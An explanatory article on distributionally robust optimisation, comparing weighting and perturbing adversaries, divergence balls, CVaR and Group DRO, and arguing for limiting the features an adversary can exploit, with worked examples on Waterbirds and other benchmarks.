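# Limiting the features an adversary can exploit in robust training

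## Robust training as a game between a learner and an adversary

Robust training is a family of machine learning methods that prepare a model for data unlike the data it learned from. Training is set up as a game in which the model, called the learner, tries to keep its errors low while an adversary makes the training data harder, either by giving more weight to some examples or by altering the inputs. The approach grew out of robust optimisation, a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that still work well when some quantities in the problem are uncertain. The learner becomes robust only to the changes the adversary can make, so its robustness depends on what the adversary is allowed to do, and in particular on which features of the data the adversary can exploit.

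### What an average hides

Ordinary training involves no adversary. Given n examples, each an input x with a label y, it looks for the model h with the lowest average loss,

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Every example counts the same, which means that a group of examples counts in proportion to its size. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, make this explicit by writing the average as a sum over groups, $\sum_g p_g L_g(h)$, where $p_g$ is the share of group g in the data and $L_g$ is its own average loss. A group with a share of 1% can have a very high loss before the sum moves much.

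Waterbirds, for example, is a small set of bird photographs used to train models to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained a standard image classifier on this data with ERM and reached an average accuracy of 97.3%. The table uses their accuracies, and its last column multiplies each group's error rate by that group's share.

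| Group | Share of training data | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99.3% | 5.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96.3% | 8.1 |
| Landbird on water | 3.8% | 73.3% | 10.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 1.2% | 72.6% | 3.3 |

The classifier gets more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong, yet these mistakes account for only about 3 errors in every 1,000 images. The problem shows up in the *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which here is 72.6%. It can also differ a good deal between models with the same average accuracy. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained the same type of network on the same data until it fitted every training image. Their model got the same 97.3% on average, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Liu and colleagues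 had tuned theirs, the model with 72.6%, for its worst group.

Suppose the four groups were equally common where the classifier is used, but the images within each group stayed the same. The classifier's accuracy would fall from 97.3% to 85.4%. A change like this, in only the proportions of the groups, is called a *group shift*. The training distribution is a mixture $P = \sum_g p_g P_g$, and the new distribution $Q = \sum_g q_g P_g$ has the same components $P_g$ in different proportions.

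The classifier fails on the two small groups because it has learned to rely partly on the background. The bird's shape and plumage are *core features*, which determine the label. The background is a *spurious feature*, which only correlates with the label in the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, call these causally relevant and confounding features. They note that research on shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to other signals) mostly describes the same problem. One of their examples is a model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that relied on markers specific to each hospital. The markers correlated with how common pneumonia was at the hospital, so the model scored well as long as the test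 images came from the same hospitals. Neural networks are prone to this because, when several features predict the label, training tends to settle on the ones that are easiest to fit.

### The min-max objective

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average over the training data with the worst average over a set of possible distributions:

$$\min_h \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big].$$

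The set $\mathcal{Q}$ is the *uncertainty set*. The adversary picks the distribution in it that gives the current model the highest loss, and the learner picks the model for which this highest loss is lowest. If the data at deployment follow a distribution in the set, the model's expected loss on them cannot exceed the inner maximum. This guarantee does not extend to distributions outside the set.

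Most DRO methods build their uncertainty sets by reweighting the training data. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, set out the step: the expected loss under Q equals the expected loss under the training distribution P once each example's loss is multiplied by the ratio of its probabilities under Q and under P. Writing w for that ratio gives the game with a *weighting adversary*,

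$$\min_h \; \max_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w(x,y)\,\ell(h(x), y)\big], \qquad w \ge 0, \quad \mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1.$$

A weight of 3 makes an example count as though it occurred three times as often. The weights must average 1, since otherwise the adversary could raise the loss by giving every example more weight. An example with zero probability in the training distribution still has zero probability after any reweighting. For instance, the adversary can make waterbirds on land common, but it cannot put a bird on a city street if no training image shows one.

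A *perturbing adversary* leaves the weights alone and changes the examples themselves:

$$\min_h \; \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(h(x + d), y)\big].$$

Here d is a change added to the input, which may differ between examples, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those below a certain size. The familiar case is the adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which a classifier gets wrong. The same form applies when x stands for the activations inside a network instead of its input. The label y stays fixed, so the objective assumes that no allowed change makes a different label correct. This assumption is less likely to hold as $\mathcal{D}$ gets larger.

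In both forms, training usually proceeds by small steps that move the adversary's weights or changes in the direction that raises the loss and the learner's parameters in the direction that lowers it. With neural networks, this process is not guaranteed to reach the true solution of the game, although Michel and colleagues point to evidence that the resulting models are useful anyway.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that training once with fixed weights can give the same model as the game, but finding the right weights requires solving the robust problem first. For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, they give a counterexample with two data points where the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and any fixed weights give a loss of 1.0. Their experiments partly agree with this. Weighting groups by the inverse of their frequency did nearly as well as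 the game on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4% for the worst group). On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, it reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for plain ERM and 77.7% for the game.

### Common uncertainty sets

When nothing is known about the groups, a standard choice is to allow every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. An *f-divergence* measures that distance by how far the weights stray from 1, and an *f-divergence ball* is the set of all distributions that keep the measure below a radius κ:

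$$D_f(Q \,\Vert\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[f(w)\big] \le \kappa, \qquad f \text{ convex}, \; f(1) = 0.$$

Different functions $f$ give different balls. The function $f(w) = w\log w$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(w) = \tfrac12 (w-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence as defined in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020).

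CVaR DRO caps the weights directly. CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a term from finance, and the rule is that no example may receive a weight above 1/α, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1. The adversary's best move is then to give the full 1/α to the examples with the highest losses and nothing to the rest, so the objective equals the average loss on the worst α-fraction of the data. With α = 1 this is ERM, and as α shrinks it approaches the loss on the single hardest example. Levy and colleagues also use an equivalent form with a threshold η,

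$$\min_{\eta} \; \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(\ell_i - \eta,\, 0\big) \Big\},$$

in which examples with a loss below η drop out and the others count by how far they exceed it.

CVaR DRO is appealing because it protects groups nobody has identified. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, the adversary can put all its weight on that group, so the CVaR loss is at least as high as the group's loss. But the bound can be very loose. The classifier in the table above gets 2.7% of all images wrong. If α is 1.2%, the share of waterbirds on land, the adversary can select only misclassified images. The learner then faces an error rate of 100%, although the actual rate for the worst group is 27.4%. Half of the classifier's errors come from the two large groups.

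Group DRO takes the opposite approach and requires someone to label the group of every training example. Its adversary may change only the proportions of these groups. Since the loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, the worst mixture puts everything on one group, and the objective becomes

$$\min_h \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\big[\ell(h(x), y)\big].$$

Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight for each group. After each training example, their method multiplies the weight of the example's group by a factor that increases with the loss and rescales all the weights to sum to 1. The learner then takes a step proportional to that group's current weight. This adds less than 5% to the running time.

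Group DRO has an effect only while some training loss remains. A large network can fit every training example, and once the loss is close to zero in every group, it hardly matters how the adversary distributes the weight. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, Sagawa and colleagues obtained a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1% with both ERM and Group DRO under standard settings. When they penalised large parameters much more heavily, the network could no longer fit the training data perfectly, and worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with Group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ERM. The effect is less clear-cut on Waterbirds, where Group DRO was already ahead under standard settings (76.9% against 60.0%).

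A more recent objection is that group DRO ranks groups by their raw loss, but a group may have a high loss simply because its inputs contain little information about the label. Konti and colleagues study patients who have undergone different medical tests, where this plainly happens, and subtract from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss it could reach. The concern seems minor in Waterbirds, because the same birds are pasted onto both backgrounds.

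Liu and colleagues proposed Just Train Twice (JTT) for training without group labels. JTT briefly trains a first model with ERM and collects the training examples it misclassifies. It then trains a second model with those examples repeated many times. The example weights stay fixed during this second training, so no adversary revises them as the learner improves.

### Five datasets

Much of the evidence on limited adversaries comes from the same five datasets.

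| Dataset | Task | Groups or domains | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird, from a photograph | Four groups: label and background | Worst-group accuracy |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, from a portrait | Four groups: label and gender | Worst-group accuracy |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not, from an online comment | 16 overlapping groups: label and identity mentioned | Worst-group accuracy |
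| FMoW | One of 62 building or land-use types, from a satellite image | Year and five world regions | Average and worst-region accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or not, from a patch of lymph-node tissue | Five hospitals | Average accuracy on an unseen hospital |

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another, using ocean and lake for water and bamboo and broadleaf forest for land. The training set has only 4,795 images, 56 of which show waterbirds on land. The test set has equal numbers of each type of bird on each background, which makes accuracy on rare groups easier to estimate. To report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions. Because they chose the spurious feature themselves, and it is easy to see, good results on Waterbirds provide little evidence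 that a method can handle spurious features nobody has thought of.

CelebA is larger, and its correlation was not deliberately introduced. Of its 162,770 training portraits, 1,387 show blond men, and classifiers trained with ERM do badly on these. CivilComments contains comments on online news articles. Classifiers learn to associate toxicity with the mere mention of certain groups, so the benchmark records whether a comment mentions any of eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White). A comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap, unlike those in the definition of group shift.

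The commonly used version of CivilComments comes from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues that also includes FMoW and Camelyon17. FMoW, or Functional Map of the World, has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. Both sets cover all regions, but with far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. FMoW therefore combines a group shift across regions with a shift to years missing from the training data. Camelyon17 tests on a new domain, since its test patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training set. Earlier work on similar data suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. Reweighting the training hospitals cannot reproduce a stain that none of them uses, so there is less reason to expect a weighting adversary to help on Camelyon17, and the dataset is best treated as a test of whether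 the adversary does harm.

### Amount of shift and kind of shift

One can restrict an adversary by limiting either how far the weights move from the training distribution, as a divergence ball does, or which sets of examples the weight can move to. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) points out that shrinking the ball's radius reduces the total weight that can pass from one set of examples to another, but still lets the adversary choose any two sets. The paper introduces BR-DRO, a method that confines a learned weighting adversary to simple features.

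The Waterbirds classifier from the start of this section shows how much this matters. The figures below come from the group shares and accuracies given there, with the classifier fixed and distance measured by chi-square divergence.

| Distribution | Distance from training data | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training proportions | 0 | 2.7% |
| All four groups equally common | 3.1 | 14.6% |
| Only waterbirds on land | 41 | 27.4% |
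| Worst distribution of any kind within distance 3.1 | 3.1 | 43% |

Suppose the classifier must be prepared for a shift that makes the four groups equally common. A divergence ball needs a radius of at least 3.1 to include that distribution. But a ball of this size also includes every distribution that puts all its weight on any 14% of the images, even if those images have nothing in common. The adversary can therefore raise the error rate to 43%, about three times what the intended shift would produce, by putting weight on individual misclassified images from all four groups.

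An adversary whose weights may depend only on the label and the background must instead give all waterbirds on land the same weight, including the 72.6% that the classifier gets right. Even when it moves more than thirteen times as far from the training data by the same measure, it produces an error rate of only 27.4%. Sagawa and colleagues describe Group DRO as having a wider radius with fewer degrees of freedom. In real training, the learner would respond to the adversary and the figures would change, but the two adversaries would still differ in what they can reach.

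Reducing the radius of a divergence ball is not a substitute for limiting the features an adversary can use. A small enough radius makes the worst case mild, but the ball then no longer contains the shift the learner needs to prepare for. Michel and colleagues state two requirements for a useful uncertainty set: it should cover the test distributions of interest, and some model should do well on every distribution in the set. With a divergence bound, only the radius can be adjusted to meet both requirements. A limit on features can meet both when the shift follows those features, but not when it follows others. For example, if blurred images become more common, an adversary that can use only label and background cannot single them out, so training does not prepare the learner for them.

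A perturbing adversary can be limited in how much it changes each feature or in which features it changes. Suppose a learner scores an input by a weighted sum of its features, $\sum_i a_i x_i$. If the adversary may change each feature by at most ε, it can shift the score by up to $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. If it may change only the features in some set S, it can shift the score by up to $\varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} |a_i|$. Lowering ε shrinks the allowed change to every feature, but the adversary can still change features that never vary in practice. Removing those features from S prevents this and still lets the adversary change the rest by up to ε.

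## Deciding whether the adversary needs limits

A limit leaves the learner unprotected against the shifts it rules out, so it is worth checking first whether an unrestricted weighting adversary, which can choose any weights inside a divergence ball or below the CVaR cap, would be good enough. Such an adversary can fail because its objective ranks classifiers just as ordinary training does, because it puts its weight on odd examples that have nothing in common, or because the available data are not enough to estimate its worst case.

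### When the worst case adds nothing to the average

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that minimising the worst-case error rate over an f-divergence ball gives the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error rate. Their main theorem concerns the 0-1 loss, whose average is the error rate.

Take a classifier with error rate e. The adversary gains only by putting weight on the classifier's mistakes, and every mistake is worth the same to it. Start from any weights it might choose, replace the weights of all the mistakes by their average, and do the same for the correctly classified examples. The weighted error does not change, and because f is convex, the divergence cannot rise. The adversary therefore loses nothing by using just two weights, $w_1$ for mistakes and $w_0$ for everything else, and its problem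 becomes

$$\max_{w_0,\,w_1 \ge 0} \; e\,w_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad e\,w_1 + (1-e)\,w_0 = 1, \quad e f(w_1) + (1-e) f(w_0) \le \kappa.$$

The worst-case error now depends on the classifier only through its error rate e, so two classifiers with the same error rate have the same worst-case error even if they get different examples wrong.

It remains to show that a higher error rate always means a higher worst-case error. Suppose the first classifier has a worst-case error v below 1, and a second classifier has a higher error rate e′. If e′ is at least v, the adversary can push the error above v by giving the second classifier's mistakes a weight above 1. If e′ is less than v, the adversary can put a total weight of v on the second classifier's mistakes. These mistakes make up a larger share of the examples, so each gets less weight than the first classifier's mistakes did, and the weight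 on the correct examples also moves closer to 1. This uses less than the permitted divergence, so the adversary has room to push the error above v. The classifier with the lowest error rate therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

For the chi-square divergence the two-weight problem has an explicit solution,

$$v(e) = e + \sqrt{2\kappa\, e(1-e)},$$

which holds until v reaches 1. With e = 2.7% and κ = 3.1 it gives the 43% found earlier for the Waterbirds classifier. The other Waterbirds classifier described earlier has the same average accuracy, so its worst-case error is also 43%, although it gets only 60.0% of its worst group right instead of 72.6%. A classifier that got 91% right in every group would come out at 80%, so this objective would rank it last.

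CVaR DRO behaves the same way. As Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) note in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, the adversary can multiply the weight of each mistake by up to 1/α, until the mistakes hold all the weight, so the worst-case error is the smaller of e/α and 1.

These results hold only if the worst-case error is below 1 and the classifier is deterministic. Classifiers with a worst-case error of 1 all tie on the objective, and with a chi-square radius of 3.1 the worst-case error reaches 1 when the average error rate is about 14%. To show why determinism matters, Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on any given example. Each model has an error rate of 100% on its worst 10% of the data. If the system picks one of the five at random for each prediction, the expected error on the worst 10% is only 20%, and the average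 accuracy is still 90%. Randomizing avoids the theorem's conclusion without limiting the adversary, but the adversary can still choose mislabelled examples.

In practice the condition on the loss matters most, because neural networks train on a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss, such as cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues extend their result to common losses of this kind, but in a weaker form. With unlimited data and no restriction on the learner, DRO can again arrive at the best classifier for the training distribution. With finite data and a binary task, they show that any solution DRO training converges to is also one that ERM would converge to with a *steeper* loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors and so is more sensitive to outliers. For a learner of limited size, a steeper loss can lead to a different classifier. The classifiers do differ in experiments, though not in a consistent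 direction. On Waterbirds, Michel and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 44.7% for CVaR DRO and 68.3% for ERM, with a spread of 14 points between the CVaR runs. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* reports 75.5% for CVaR DRO and 71.0% for ERM. The theorem establishes that worst-case error over a divergence ball is useless for choosing between trained classifiers, because it ranks them by average accuracy, but it doesn't establish that unrestricted DRO never changes which classifier is learned.

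The proof also needs the adversary to be free to set every example's weight separately. Hu and colleagues remove that freedom by making all examples in a group share one weight. For the chi-square divergence, with a radius small enough that no weight would become negative, the worst-case error is then

$$e + \sqrt{2\kappa}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_g p_g (e_g - e)^2},$$

where $e_g$ is the error rate in group g. The second term is now the spread between groups, which a classifier can reduce by doing equally well on all of them. At the same radius of 3.1, the Waterbirds classifier with 72.6% on its worst group has a worst-case error of 17%, and the classifier with 91% in every group has one of 9%, which puts it ahead.

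Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets, measuring error under the worst change in the proportions of classes or subclasses. Training against a group-limited adversary did better than ERM in 11 of 12 comparisons, while training against an unrestricted one did better than ERM in only 2. On Adult, a census dataset, the worst-case error was 30.4% for both ERM and unrestricted DRO but 19.1% with the limit, which raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. Training and evaluation used the same groups, so these results show the benefit of a limit that matches the shift.

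### High losses with no shared feature

An unrestricted adversary's choices depend only on the loss, and examples can have a high loss for unrelated reasons. Suppose a learner is training on 1,000 images of landbirds. It does well on 900 that show birds on land, but badly on 40 that show them on water, because it has learned to rely on the background. The other 60 also show birds on land but are hard for various reasons, such as being blurred, showing only a tail, or having the wrong label.

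| Images | Number | Loss on each | Weight under CVaR DRO at 5% | Weight if the adversary sees only the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on land | 900 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.21 |
| On water | 40 | 2.0 | 0 | 20 |
| Hard, on land | 60 | 3.0 | 20 on any 50 of them | 0.21 |

CVaR DRO with α = 5% puts all its weight on the 50 images with the highest losses, all of which are hard images. The 40 images on water get no weight until the learner has brought the loss on at least 11 hard images below 2.0. Raising α to 10% includes the images on water, but the 60 hard images still get 60% of the weight. No setting of α gives an image on water more weight than a hard image, because CVaR never gives an example with a lower loss more weight than one with a higher loss.

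If the adversary can use only the background, with the same cap of 20 on the weights, it has to give the same weight to every image with the same background, so only the average loss on each background matters. That average is 2.0 on water and 0.28 on land, where the 60 hard images are averaged with 900 easy ones. The adversary therefore raises the weight of the images on water to the cap, which gives them 80% of the total weight, and spreads the rest evenly over the land images. The hard images would have to make up nearly two thirds of the land images for the average loss on land to exceed 2.0.

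*DORO* (2021) gives evidence that this happens in real data. The experiment used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. With CVaR and chi-square DRO, test accuracy was lower than with ERM, both on average and for the worst of four demographic groups, and it fluctuated sharply during training. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was not the cause. The experimenters then trained with ERM, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until 1,000 were gone. On the remaining data, both DRO methods were stable and performed well, but flipping a fifth of the labels brought both problems back. Removing the highest-loss examples probably also removed some difficult but valid ones, so the experiment does not show how many of the 1,000 were outliers.

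*DORO* does not restrict the adversary's features. Instead, it has the adversary ignore a chosen fraction of the examples, those with the highest losses. In the bird example, ignoring the top 6% removes exactly the 60 hard images, and the adversary focuses on the birds on water. But this works only because the hard images have the higher loss. If the images on water had the higher loss, the same rule would remove all 40 of them and 20 of the hard images. A limit on features does not depend on which group has the higher loss.

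There is also reason to expect the groups that matter to have a simple description. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* argues that when a network fails on a minority because it relies on an easy spurious feature, that same feature separates the minority from the majority, and even a very limited adversary can find it. Randomly mislabelled examples share no such feature. The argument covers only failures caused by relying on a simple feature, but a learner can also fail on a group because it has seen too few examples of it.

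### A worst case that the data cannot pin down

An adversary with many options also makes the worst-case loss hard to estimate, partly because the estimate rests on fewer examples. At 5%, the CVaR loss for 1,000 images averages only the 50 highest losses. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Duchi and Namkoong (2018) prove upper and lower bounds showing that robustness sometimes slows the rate at which a learner improves with more data. The lower bound means that a better algorithm cannot always avoid this slowdown.

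The other reason is that the adversary searches for the worst result, and the more groups it can choose from, the more that result tends to reflect chance. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 10% on every group, and the adversary has 50 independent test images for each. If it can choose between two groups, the worse one will show an error rate of about 12% on average. If it can choose among 1,000, the worst will typically show about 26%, with 13 of its 50 images wrong, although the classifier is no worse on that group than on any other. In training, the learner would then try to correct a weakness that does not exist. Generalisation bounds describe how this gap between measured and true error grows with the adversary's freedom.

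One response is to limit the adversary just enough to make estimation possible. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) does this by restricting the adversary to smooth functions. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* objects that the set of allowed weightings grows with the amount of data, so on a large dataset the adversary can again single out mislabelled and hard examples. The objection seems right if noise is the main concern. More data reduces the estimation error but does not by itself lower the share of mislabelled examples, and the theorem of Hu and colleagues holds even when the training distribution is known exactly.

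Another option is to choose a set of attributes and allow any subpopulation of a given size that they can define. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) do this to test finished models in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. Their method first estimates the model's performance at each value of the attributes, then uses those estimates to find the worst subpopulation. They prove that the number of attributes affects the error only through the first step. This lets users consider complicated combinations of attributes without listing every group in advance.

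### When a limit hides the real shift

The arguments so far assume that the hard examples are a distraction. Suppose instead that the 60 hard images in the bird example all show birds partly hidden by branches, and that the classifier will run on cameras in dense forest, where half the images look like that. ERM gives these images 6% of the total weight, and CVaR DRO gives them all of it. An adversary limited to the background gives them only 1.25%, because it moves weight from land to water. Limiting the adversary therefore prepares the classifier for the forest less well than ERM would, and the reported worst-case loss doesn't show this because it compares only backgrounds.

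A limit can also fail when the adversary has access to all the right attributes but cannot combine them. For example, a face classifier might have an error rate of 10% on young men and old women and 30% on young women and old men, with all four groups equally large. Its error rate is then 20% for men, women, the young and the old. If the adversary's weight for each person is the sum of a term for age and a term for sex, no choice of terms raises the weighted error above 20%, and the model appears equally good for everyone. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* cites a similar concern, that a method that protects a few groups fixed in advance may neglect the subgroups within them. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering.

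Unrestricted adversaries sometimes find the right group. Duchi and Namkoong report that their approach often improved performance on real tasks, including tasks with unknown subpopulations. Michel and colleagues tested several methods on a sentiment dataset in which the added word "So," goes with a positive label in about 95% of examples. ERM got only 2.2% of the worst group right, while DRO with a KL ball reached 28.1% and CVaR DRO 24.4%. The two DRO methods probably did better because ERM had learned to rely on the added word and got nearly all the exceptions wrong, so the exceptions made up most of the high losses. ERM's average accuracy of 95.1% fits this explanation. On a dataset of hateful and abusive tweets, the same two methods scored below ERM on the worst group (17.5% and 11.2%, against 19.6%), although these figures varied by several points between runs.

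The adversary can therefore use the loss alone if the examples with the highest losses largely overlap with the group that will become more common. When the overlap is small, it needs a limit that still lets it find that group.

### Questions to ask before choosing a limit

1. *Are the groups labelled?* If every training example has a group label and the shift is likely to follow those groups, Group DRO already supplies the limit. Rough groupings can be enough: Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subclasses, or the time and place of data collection. If only a small validation set has group labels, they can still help to tune a learned adversary. Group labels do not solve the problem of wrong class labels, however. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, study known groups with arbitrary label noise. Even for a single neuron, they can guarantee only a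 loss within a constant factor of the best achievable on the worst group, plus a small error. They note that no efficient algorithm can bring that factor down to 1 in their setting, even with only one group.

2. *Are the class labels noisy?* Looking through the hundred or so training examples with the highest losses is a cheap way to find out. If many of them have wrong labels and nothing else in common, that is a strong argument for a limit. Errors from a single source need more care. If one annotator mislabelled every photograph from one lake, the mistakes share a simple feature, and a limited adversary may give more weight to all of them. It is better to correct or remove such labels first, or to hide that feature from the adversary.

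3. *Is the expected shift simple?* A useful test is to write down what is likely to change, such as the lighting, the region or the mix of customers, and to check whether one or two attributes describe it. If the shift depends on combinations of attributes, the adversary must be able to form those combinations. If nobody can say what will change, a tight limit is a gamble, and it makes sense to train an unrestricted adversary as well for comparison.

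4. *Can an attacker choose the features?* Changes in weather or customer mix do not seek out a model's mistakes, but a spammer does. Someone who can keep resending whatever gets past a filter raises the frequency of exactly those messages, much as an unrestricted weighting adversary does. A limit to simple features would then exclude a realistic threat. Any limit should instead follow from what the attacker is able to change, and if that includes the content of the messages, the learner needs a perturbing adversary too.

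## Choosing what the adversary sees and how large its model is

Once a limit seems worthwhile, the simplest kind is one built in before training starts. The designer chooses which inputs the weighting adversary receives and what kind of function turns them into weights. Write z for what the adversary sees, which could be a group label, a few attributes or the whole example. Its weight is then a function w(z), and

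$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(z)\,\ell\big] = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(z)\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell \mid z]\big].$$

Examples with the same z share a weight, so the adversary can respond only to their average loss. Giving the adversary more inputs never lowers the worst case it can reach, because it can ignore them. For the Waterbirds classifier with 72.6% accuracy on its worst group, the table gives the highest error rate each adversary can produce with no cap on its weights.

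| Adversary sees | Images it picks | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All images equally | 2.7% |
| Label | Waterbirds | 4.9% |
| Background | Images with water | 7.1% |
| Label and background | Waterbirds on land | 27.4% |
| Everything | Misclassified images | 100% |

An adversary that sees only the background makes the classifier worse at recognizing waterbirds on land, the group with the lowest accuracy. It moves weight to the images with water, 85% of which show waterbirds, a combination the classifier handles well.

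The adversary's inputs also determine which kinds of shift it can imitate. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, distinguishes three kinds. In a *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs x change but the labels for a given x stay the same. In a *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels y change but the inputs for a given label stay the same. In a *concept shift*, the labels for a given x change. Weights of the form w(x) produce only covariate shifts, and weights of the form w(y) produce only label shifts. To imitate a concept shift, the adversary needs both x and y.

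### Groups, topics and difficulty bins

The adversary has the least freedom when the groups are predefined, as in Group DRO, because it sets only one weight per group. If the data has no group labels, an algorithm can infer the groups.

For text, one option is a topic model, which sorts documents by the words that tend to occur together. The adversary then chooses how much each topic counts. When Michel and colleagues tested this on sentiment data with the added word "so,", worst-group accuracy was only 5.2%, compared with 2.2% for ERM. This is probably because "so," at the start of a film review has nothing to do with the film's subject, which means every topic contains reviews with and without it. On the hateful and abusive tweets, the topic model scored 16.5%, below ERM's 19.6%, although both figures varied by more than 5 points between runs.

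Another option is to group examples by how difficult the learner currently finds them. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, do this for language models that learn mathematics by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker rewards the correct ones, and training makes the better answers more likely. Their method, Prompt-GDRO, works as follows:

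1. For each problem, it records whether at least one of eight sampled answers is correct, and averages this over the most recent attempts.
2. It sorts the problems into ten bins by this success rate. A problem changes bins only when its rate crosses the boundary by a clear margin, so that chance does not move it back and forth.
3. It keeps a running average of the loss per problem in each bin. Averaging stops a large bin from attracting weight merely because it is large.
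4. It multiplies the training signal of every problem in a bin by a factor that grows exponentially with the bin's running loss, up to a cap.

Exponential weights are a softened version of Group DRO. If $L_b$ is the loss in bin b and B is the number of bins, weights proportional to $e^{\eta L_b}$ correspond to the objective

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b},$$

which exceeds the loss of the worst bin by at most $\log B/\eta$. With ten bins, the difference is at most 2.3/η. A larger η brings the objective closer to the worst bin, but makes the weights more sensitive to noise in the estimated losses.

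Panaganti and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 14,100 problems. The share of benchmark problems with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, which can exaggerate the gain if one method fluctuates more than another. The paper also tests a method that leaves the weights alone and uses the bins to decide how many answers to sample for each problem. It reached 56.1%, 62.3% and 67.8%, so difficulty bins seem useful for directing effort, but the results don't show that adversarial weights are necessary. In a smaller study on MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% to 39.6%. The adversary in that study spread its weight over about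 24 groups, so they cannot have been the same ten bins.

Difficulty bins limit how precisely the adversary can target examples, but they do not tie its weights to a feature that the examples share. A problem whose answer key is wrong ends up in the lowest bin, alongside problems that are genuinely hard. In this application, the training algorithm removes much of the danger because it standardises the rewards among the answers to each problem. When every answer fails, there is no reward signal for the weight to multiply. Early in training, the adversary gave more weight to problems with a higher success rate than the typical problem. In supervised learning, a mislabelled example keeps a large loss, so the same bins would offer less protection.

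### Covariates only

Duchi and colleagues allow any shift in the inputs but hide the labels from the adversary. Their approach, *marginal DRO*, assumes that a subpopulation makes up at least a fraction α of the inputs and that the labels for a given input are distributed in the same way everywhere. Its worst case is the CVaR of the expected loss at each input,

$$\min_\eta \Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta,\,0\big)\big]\Big\},$$

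whereas ordinary CVaR DRO, which they call *joint* DRO, uses the loss ℓ of each individual example. Suppose one label in ten is wrong at random and a classifier makes no mistakes of its own. Measured against the recorded labels, its error rate is 10% for every kind of input. Joint DRO with α = 10% puts all its weight on the wrong labels and arrives at an error rate of 100%. An adversary that sees only x must give right and wrong labels for the same x equal weight, so it cannot push the error above 10%. The two objectives agree only when x fully determines the label.

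The difficulty is that most inputs occur only once in a dataset, and one example is not enough to estimate the expected loss at x. Duchi and colleagues therefore rewrite the expectation in the formula as a search over functions of the input,

$$\max_{h:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]} \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,(\ell-\eta)\big].$$

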